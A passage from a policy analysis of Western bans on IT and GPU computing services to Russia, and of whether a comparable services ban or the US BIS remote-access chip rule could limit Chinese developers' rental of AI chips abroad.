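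There seems to be no such study of the services bans. One could compare how the use of software on the EU's list changed with how the use of other software changed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the share of private Russian companies using Western CAD fell from 60% to 40% in the two years around the ban, while the share using Western word processors fell from 60% to 50%. If both would have fallen equally without the ban, the ban caused the extra 10-point fall in CAD use.

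This would remove some of the other causes, because payment problems and emigration affect both kinds of software, as does Decree 1875 where it applies. But the comparison could understate the ban's effect, because CAD is harder to replace than a word processor and its use might have fallen more slowly without the ban. Vendors also cut off products that weren't on the list, which would make the ban's effect look even smaller.

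The American ban covers only Russia, but some providers, such as Help Scout, cut off Belarus at the same time, which limits Belarus's usefulness as a comparison.

To estimate the ban's effect on GPU rentals, a researcher could study European hosts that still served Russian companies in autumn 2025, comparing their GPU rentals with their ordinary server rentals before and after 25 November. The hosts' private customers in Russia, whom the ban doesn't cover, would make another comparison group. Finding out whether the ban reduced Russian computing or only moved it would also require records from providers in other countries.

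The main obstacle to measuring the bans' effect is a lack of data. Makarin and Nigmatulina could use customs records, but subscriptions to browser-based software don't pass through customs. The central bank's total for foreign IT services doesn't separate CAD software from GPU rental. Cloud providers and banks hold the useful records but have little reason to publish them.

### Higher costs or faster substitution?

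Technical debt, expensive migrations and old software without updates suggest that the bans may hurt Russia over time. A German Council on Foreign Relations report, summarised in Re: Russia's *Artisanal Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), predicted that Russia would soon reach the limits of its digitalisation. Three years later, that forecast looks too strong, since the Russian cloud market is growing quickly and most companies have kept their systems running. Slower damage remains plausible, because software such as an old CAD program becomes less useful each year as new machines, file formats and security threats appear.

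The other view is that the bans mainly speed up substitution. Gateway House argues that Russia's technology sector should have collapsed after Western companies left, but didn't. By November 2026, CNews' *От замены софта к цифровому суверенитету* (2026) was describing the emergency phase of replacement as giving way to planned operation. A company that has moved to a Russian or Chinese supplier may never come back, so the West would lose both the customer and the power to cut it off.

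Russia can also replace foreign products with domestic ones and still depend on imports. Simola (2026), in *Revisiting Russian war-time import substitution*, a brief from the Bank of Finland's research institute, finds that Russia still relies heavily on imported technology, particularly sophisticated components and machinery. The Russian company T-Bank builds its models on Chinese ones, and the Russian cloud provider Selectel uses American chips.

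For software, the bans alone have probably done less damage than the exits of 2022, which came first and removed many of the most important vendors. The bans' clearest effect may be to stop those vendors from returning. SAP or Dassault can't start selling updates again when public attention fades, unless a national authority approves it. That makes it easier for a company like Severstal to decide to pay for a Russian replacement, and riskier for one like Rosneft to wait.

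The GPU ban is a year old, and its effect probably depends less on Russian software than on spare chips in other countries. The pump maker would need years to replace its CAD system, but it could move a simulation to a foreign GPU in an afternoon if it found a provider willing to sell to it.

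## Could the same model control remote access to AI chips?

The European model would work for some rented AI chips but not others. If the US banned its companies from renting AI chips to Chinese developers, the ban would cover American clouds everywhere, including data centres inside the US that the current export rule probably doesn't cover. It wouldn't cover a foreign operator that owns American-designed chips, though an export rule does, at least on paper.

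### How the US now controls remote access

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, even one in another country. It confirmed in May 2026 that this still applies, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a data centre from renting such chips to the same subsidiary, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

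Chinese developers made use of this. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how they legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. In November some of these developers were trying to reserve foreign capacity before the rules tightened, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

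The rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant volume" of computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS decides on applications case by case. (The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips, because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

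"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. At the speed assumed in the earlier Russian example, 760 H100s would take about 380 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold.

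The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as one system, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after the chips have arrived. The owner or operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than a services ban, which would make the existing rental illegal on a fixed date, because it instead puts the operator's next delivery of chips at risk. BIS also makes several claims about whether earlier rentals were lawful, which Morrison Foerster consider "significant but contestable".

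A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would go further by bringing remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's rules. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction, according to the official summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS could then require a licence for the rental without first showing that an export had occurred.

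The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, where it is listed as pending (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, arguing that the 2018 law doesn't explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). On 3 December 2026, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). It's unclear whether this bill is one of them.

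### Earlier proposals to control the service

In spring 2023, researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security set out options for controlling cloud computing in a two-part series, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*. That October, Egan and Heim proposed a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud providers would identify large AI customers much as banks identify account holders. They argued that controlling digital access is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a government can limit the amount of computing and suspend access at any time.

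The Commerce Department proposed similar controls in January 2024, under the same emergency powers law as OFAC's Russian ban. The draft would have required American infrastructure providers to verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict accounts from particular countries, which is close to a services ban, although the draft did not impose one on China.

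The US has also restricted services to China under export-control law. In October 2022, BIS required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even if no American item was involved. Some American engineers had to stop work there. There is therefore a precedent for regulating what Americans do for Chinese technology companies, though extending this to cloud computing would be new.

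The main objections are commercial. The former congressman Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that chip controls should stay out of the defence bill because they would harm the American AI chip industry. Tiahrt is writing about chip measures in general, but the argument may be stronger for a services ban, since a foreign cloud company could legally accept a customer that an American one had to refuse. If the foreign company bought American chips to serve that customer, Nvidia would lose little, but American cloud companies would still lose the business.

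### Article 5n(1)(h), redrafted for China

The EU's ban on high-performance computing services could become an American rule with fairly few changes:

> No United States person, wherever located, and no other person acting from the United States, may directly or indirectly provide high-performance computing services, including access to graphics processing units and comparable AI accelerators, to or for the benefit of an entity that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

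This wording takes the list of providers from the American ban on IT services and the service from the EU article. The main change is that it applies a headquarters test to the customer, whereas the EU article covers companies established in Russia. Without that test, a Chinese developer could avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore and claiming that the work was for the subsidiary.

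As in the Russian case, the test would not cover foreign companies' local subsidiaries, so an American carmaker's research lab in Shanghai could keep renting chips. A government might want to extend the test to companies established in China if it worries about Chinese staff taking models to another employer, but might not if it worries only about Chinese developers.

The draft has no threshold because Article 5n has none, so it would ban renting even one GPU for an hour to a Chinese toy company that has a chatbot. Adding BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) would allow that rental and match the export rule, but the provider would then have to work out whether several small customers belong to the same group.

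### Three ways to rent 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen wants to rent 10,000 H100s for 90 days to train a large model.

A customer might rent AI chips from an American cloud provider with a data centre in Virginia. The redrafted ban clearly prohibits this rental. The BIS rule probably doesn't, even though it refers to data centres "wherever located", because it applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. If the provider bought its chips from an American dealer, none of these has happened. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley find that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it, which supports this reading. Under the BIS rule, the US may therefore have more control over an American chip in Frankfurt than over the same chip in Virginia.

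The provider might well refuse anyway, to avoid having to defend training a Chinese model in Virginia to Congress. The Russian case also shows that large cloud providers sometimes leave a market before any law requires it.

The developer's Singapore subsidiary could instead rent the chips from an American company's site in Malaysia. The BIS rule applies in this case, because someone exported the chips to Malaysia and the customer's ultimate parent is in China. The exemption for American companies covers only the new licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination, so the operator can't rely on it to serve this customer.

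Whether the redrafted ban applies depends on how the American company is organised. A branch would have to refuse the rental, while a separate Malaysian company would not, although its American parent could not approve or assist the deal. In practice, a parent that runs the cluster's software or approves large contracts would find it hard to stay uninvolved. The US could close this gap by extending the ban to foreign companies that Americans own or control, as its sanctions on Iran and Cuba already do.

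Finally, the developer could rent from an Emirati company that owns its H100s and has no American staff or investors. The redrafted ban doesn't apply to this company, but the BIS rule does, because the chips remain subject to American export law even when a foreign company owns them. Installing them in a foreign-made server doesn't change this, because the rule disregards the usual allowance for small amounts of American content, according to Morrison Foerster.

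The rule is harder to enforce against the Emirati company because BIS can't turn off the chips or easily inspect the customer list. It can refuse to license more chips or put the company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. An operator has a strong reason to comply if it plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less reason if it already has the capacity it needs or can buy Huawei chips.

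The table compares the redrafted ban, without a threshold, with the BIS rule. The comparison is for a provider that knows who the customer is and has no licence.

| Rental by a Chinese-headquartered developer or its subsidiary | Redrafted services ban | BIS chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s from an American cloud in Virginia | Banned | Probably outside |
| 10,000 H100s from an American company's branch in Malaysia | Banned | Licence needed |
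| 10,000 H100s from an American company's Malaysian subsidiary | Depends on the parent's role | Licence needed |
| 10,000 H100s from an unconnected Emirati operator | Outside | Licence needed |
| 500 H100s from an American company's branch in Malaysia, with no other such customers | Banned | Outside, below the threshold |
| Chips with no American technology, from an American company's branch in Malaysia | Banned | Outside |

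The BIS rule also fills a gap in the sanctions on Russia, which is under a US arms embargo too. A Kazakh cloud company that neither services ban covers now needs a BIS licence to rent a Russian company more than 12 million TPP of American chips. The threshold is too high to affect the Moscow pump maker, which wants only a few chips for an afternoon.

The *Remote Access Security Act* could reach further than either instrument. Its definition of remote access appears to cover both a chip in Virginia and an American chip in Abu Dhabi, because both are under US jurisdiction. The Act would give BIS the power to write rules, but BIS would still have to decide which rentals need a licence, and it would have the same trouble enforcing its rules in Abu Dhabi.

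### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

To impose the redrafted ban the way it imposed the Russian one, the US would need a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. For Russia, President Biden relied on an emergency he had declared in April 2021.

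The need for a declared emergency is a modest obstacle. A suitable emergency for China may already exist. In August 2023 Biden declared one over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, advanced chips and quantum computing, and used it to restrict American investment in China. A president could add a ban on computing services to the same emergency or declare a new one. Presidents have to renew emergencies every year, but they do so routinely, and courts rarely question whether an emergency is real.

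IEEPA's exemption for informational materials could matter more, because it rules out even indirect regulation of such materials. In 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to bar American companies from providing services, including internet hosting, to the Chinese video app TikTok. Federal courts in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the measures, finding that they likely regulated users' videos indirectly. No appeals court settled the question, because the Biden administration withdrew the orders in 2021.

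The Shenzhen developer, or more likely its American cloud provider, could try to use those rulings, because the training data is largely text and images and the finished weights are a file that the developer wants to export. But TikTok's hosts were carrying existing material from one person to another, while a GPU provider sells processing that creates something that didn't exist when the rental began. Under several of its sanctions programmes, including the one on Iran, OFAC limits the exemption to materials "fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. If a court accepted that limit, bare GPU rental would probably fall outside the exemption.

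Access to hosted models is legally harder to restrict. When a user in Shenzhen asks an American chatbot a question, the answer crosses the border as text, the most familiar kind of information. OFAC could argue that the answer isn't fully created beforehand, because the model writes it on request. The provider could reply that the same is true of a news agency that answers a subscriber's query, and a judge might not want to let the government cut off foreigners' access to text so easily. The redrafted ban avoids the problem by covering only computing. If the US also copied the EU's ban on AI models, it should expect a lawsuit.

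The case for IEEPA's exemption is strongest for published weights, because they are complete before anyone downloads them. The exemption does not cover some materials that the government already controls for export on certain security grounds, which might once have supported restricting weights. That argument is now weaker because the November rule removed BIS's export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

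The *Remote Access Security Act* would avoid most of these problems. The 2018 export law doesn't require an emergency and has no equivalent of IEEPA's exemption, although BIS's regulations exclude most published information and software. A company could still bring a First Amendment claim, but it would find it harder to argue that Congress had withheld the power from BIS.

The Treasury, which runs OFAC, could presumably have asked for an IEEPA ban in November. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule instead. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Neither department has explained why the government used an export rule rather than an IEEPA ban. One possible reason is that an export rule reaches foreign operators, which own many of the data centres at issue.

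### How China differs from Russia

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Allied agreement | EU, US and UK ban IT services, with different coverage | No EU or British equivalent of the November rule seems to exist |
| Market for Western providers | Small, and many had left before the bans | Large, with rentals that were legal and growing |
| Alternative suppliers | Russian clouds with few chips, and third countries | Large Chinese clouds, Chinese chips, and third countries |
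| Typical workload | Business software and small GPU jobs | Includes training runs on thousands of chips |
| Threshold | None for GPUs in the EU | 12 million TPP in the BIS rule |
| Means of retaliation | Energy and some metals | Rare earths and a large export market |

Allied agreement matters most for a services ban, because each government can bind only its own providers. The 27 EU governments agreed on Article 5n after Russia invaded Ukraine. They would find it much harder to agree on a similar ban against China, which has not invaded a European country and buys a lot from Europe. Without an EU ban, the Shenzhen developer could move from an American cloud in Frankfurt to a German one. The BIS rule would cover the German cloud if it used American chips, but Germany has no obligation to help enforce it.

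The US has chosen to pressure other governments over enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor which countries tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. These threats might work on Malaysia, but they'd be expensive to carry out against the EU.

China's market gives providers a reason to resist a ban and look for gaps in it. Most large vendors had already decided that Russia wasn't worth the trouble before the bans came. A provider with a 10,000-chip Chinese customer has much more to lose, and the rush for capacity in November suggests that customers will try to sign contracts before a ban takes effect. A government that announces a ban months ahead should apply it to existing contracts, as the EU did with GPUs. The long notice and grace periods of the earlier software bans would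 give a Chinese developer time to finish its training run.

China also has better domestic alternatives than Russia, whose clouds depend on foreign chips and have few of them. It has large cloud companies and its own chip designers. Chinese chips are less capable or scarcer than Nvidia's, since otherwise Chinese developers would have little reason to rent abroad. A ban would raise costs and might delay some models, but it would also bring Chinese chipmakers customers who currently prefer Nvidia. The same argument, that a ban speeds up substitution, applies to the Russian software market, but China is much closer to having a substitute.

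US policy towards China is also less settled. The EU wants Russian companies to have no European GPUs, while the US lets some advanced chips into China under licence. The policy in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the US, and requires the buyer to screen its remote users. A services ban with no threshold would fit badly with that policy, since a Chinese company might be able to buy a chip for its office in Shenzhen but not rent the same chip in Virginia.

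Retaliation is the largest difference between the Russian and Chinese cases. Russia can hurt Europe through energy and metals, but the EU protected some of those supplies with derogations and kept the bans. The US has already withdrawn a control under pressure from China. On 29 September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to companies they owned at least half of. On 9 October China announced export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in motors, magnets and weapons.

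A month later, the US suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China's suspension of the rare-earth controls (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). The rule had been in force for about six weeks. The two governments were also negotiating over other issues, so the rule may not have been China's only target. Still, the rule used an ownership test much like the headquarters test that a remote-access control needs.

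The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, six days before BIS announced the remote-access rule. If China responds with new limits on rare earths, the rule could become another bargaining chip. If it were bargained away, providers that had spent money on complying would have dropped customers for nothing, and they might be slower to drop them next time.

### Can a provider recognise a large training run?

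A large training run should be much easier to find than a software subscription. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the Shenzhen developer's order is worth $54 million, enough to justify having the provider's lawyers spend weeks investigating one customer. Few customers were worth that effort to the small software companies that left Russia in 2024.

The order is also easy to notice because of its physical requirements. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and the customer needs them close together with fast connections, probably reserved for weeks. A provider can see this from its contract, power bills and network equipment without reading the customer's data. It may not know what the model is for, but it doesn't need to know that to apply a headquarters test with a size threshold.

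Large providers can also sell only a limited number of 10,000-chip clusters, so a regulator could ask each provider for a list of its largest customers and read all the lists in an afternoon. Russian users of CAD software are too numerous to check this way.

The size of the order gives the provider a reason to investigate the customer carefully, but the $54 million at stake also gives it an incentive not to find a problem. SAP's partners, for example, sold to companies they knew were Iranian fronts. The BIS rule's duty to investigate ownership depends on the provider's willingness to do so, so a regulator would need some way to check the provider's answers, such as audits or the power records.

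Intermediaries also make it harder to identify the final user. A Singapore reseller with local owners could rent the whole cluster and pass access to Shenzhen. The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the rental would still be illegal, but the provider would have to find out who the reseller's customer was. US officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. A provider could refuse to rent large clusters to resellers that won't name the final user, which seems reasonable for an order this size.

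The developer could split the order instead. If it rented 750 H100s in each of 14 unrelated data centres, it would have 10,500 chips, with every site below BIS's threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, but Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Fourteen data centres whose operators don't know they have the same customer don't obviously fit that description, even if the customer connects its machines over the internet.

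Slow connections make splitting the work across sites a poor substitute for using one cluster, but researchers have developed methods that let sites exchange results less often, which makes distance less of an obstacle. The developer would also have to hide 14 contracts worth about $4 million each. A central register of large rentals would expose the pattern to providers, but neither the BIS rule nor Article 5n creates one.

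A developer loses very little by splitting inference across data centres. A user's question to a chatbot doesn't depend on anyone else's, so a company can answer questions from 20 data centres with 500 chips each almost as well as from one with 10,000. Part of modern training can also be split this way. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and a developer can generate those attempts at separate sites before updating the model in one place.

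A threshold high enough to ignore small customers will also miss much of the computing that a large developer uses. Lowering it to, say, eight chips would cover more of this computing, but providers would then face the same problems as under the Russian bans: many small accounts, weak evidence about who is behind them and little money to pay for checks.

BIS's exemption for recommender systems makes this worse. Online shops and social media companies use GPUs to decide which products or videos to show, and the exemption lets Chinese companies keep renting chips for that. Some companies build both recommender systems and language models, and a provider of bare machines can't easily tell which one a customer is running. It could ask for a written promise, or require the customer to use software that the provider manages and can monitor. The Russian GPU ban is easier to apply because it has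 no such exemption.

### Would cut-offs push other countries towards their own clouds?

When an American provider cuts off a customer, a government may worry that its own companies could be next. Microsoft gave India reason to worry when it suspended Nayara Energy's email. A ban on renting chips to Chinese subsidiaries would apply to important employers in Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. Those countries' governments might decide that American-owned data centres are a risk and pay for their own, or invite Chinese companies to build them.

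A services ban would become less effective if it drove many customers away from American providers, because the US can cut off only customers who use those providers. Similarly, Russian companies that replaced SAP won't be affected by the next software ban.

Some evidence suggests that allies object to being treated as suspects. According to Morrison Foerster, the US abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in May 2025 amid protests from American industry and partner governments. The new rule is narrower but singles out five countries, including Thailand, an American treaty ally. It also favours American companies, since a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to import advanced chips while a nearby American competitor only has to file monthly reports.

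That preference makes some sense as a way to control access. If American companies own more of Malaysia's chips, a later services ban could reach more of them. But for a Malaysian minister, that is a good reason to want the country to have its own cloud.

Defenders of controls can answer that a local cloud doesn't bring much independence if it runs on American chips. The Malaysian company would escape a services ban but not the BIS rule, and it would still need Nvidia for its next upgrade. This reply is convincing as long as Nvidia's chips are clearly better than the alternatives. It also implies that the services ban would have little effect after the move, so control would depend on the chip rule.

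They can also point out that many countries want local clouds anyway, for reasons of privacy, industrial policy or pride. American sanctions may not have caused a new data centre in Malaysia, just as the EU's ban may not have caused the growth of Russian software. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers have left American clouds for fear of being cut off.

The more practical reply is to make the ban predictable. No one publicly explained which rule had required Nayara's suspension. A Malaysian bank or hospital would have little to fear from a control that named the customers it covered, applied only above a published threshold and let third-country subsidiaries appeal. The US could also promise not to use the control for email, storage or ordinary servers. Other governments might doubt that promise, since the EU's services ban started with accounting and expanded to GPUs in three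 and a half years.
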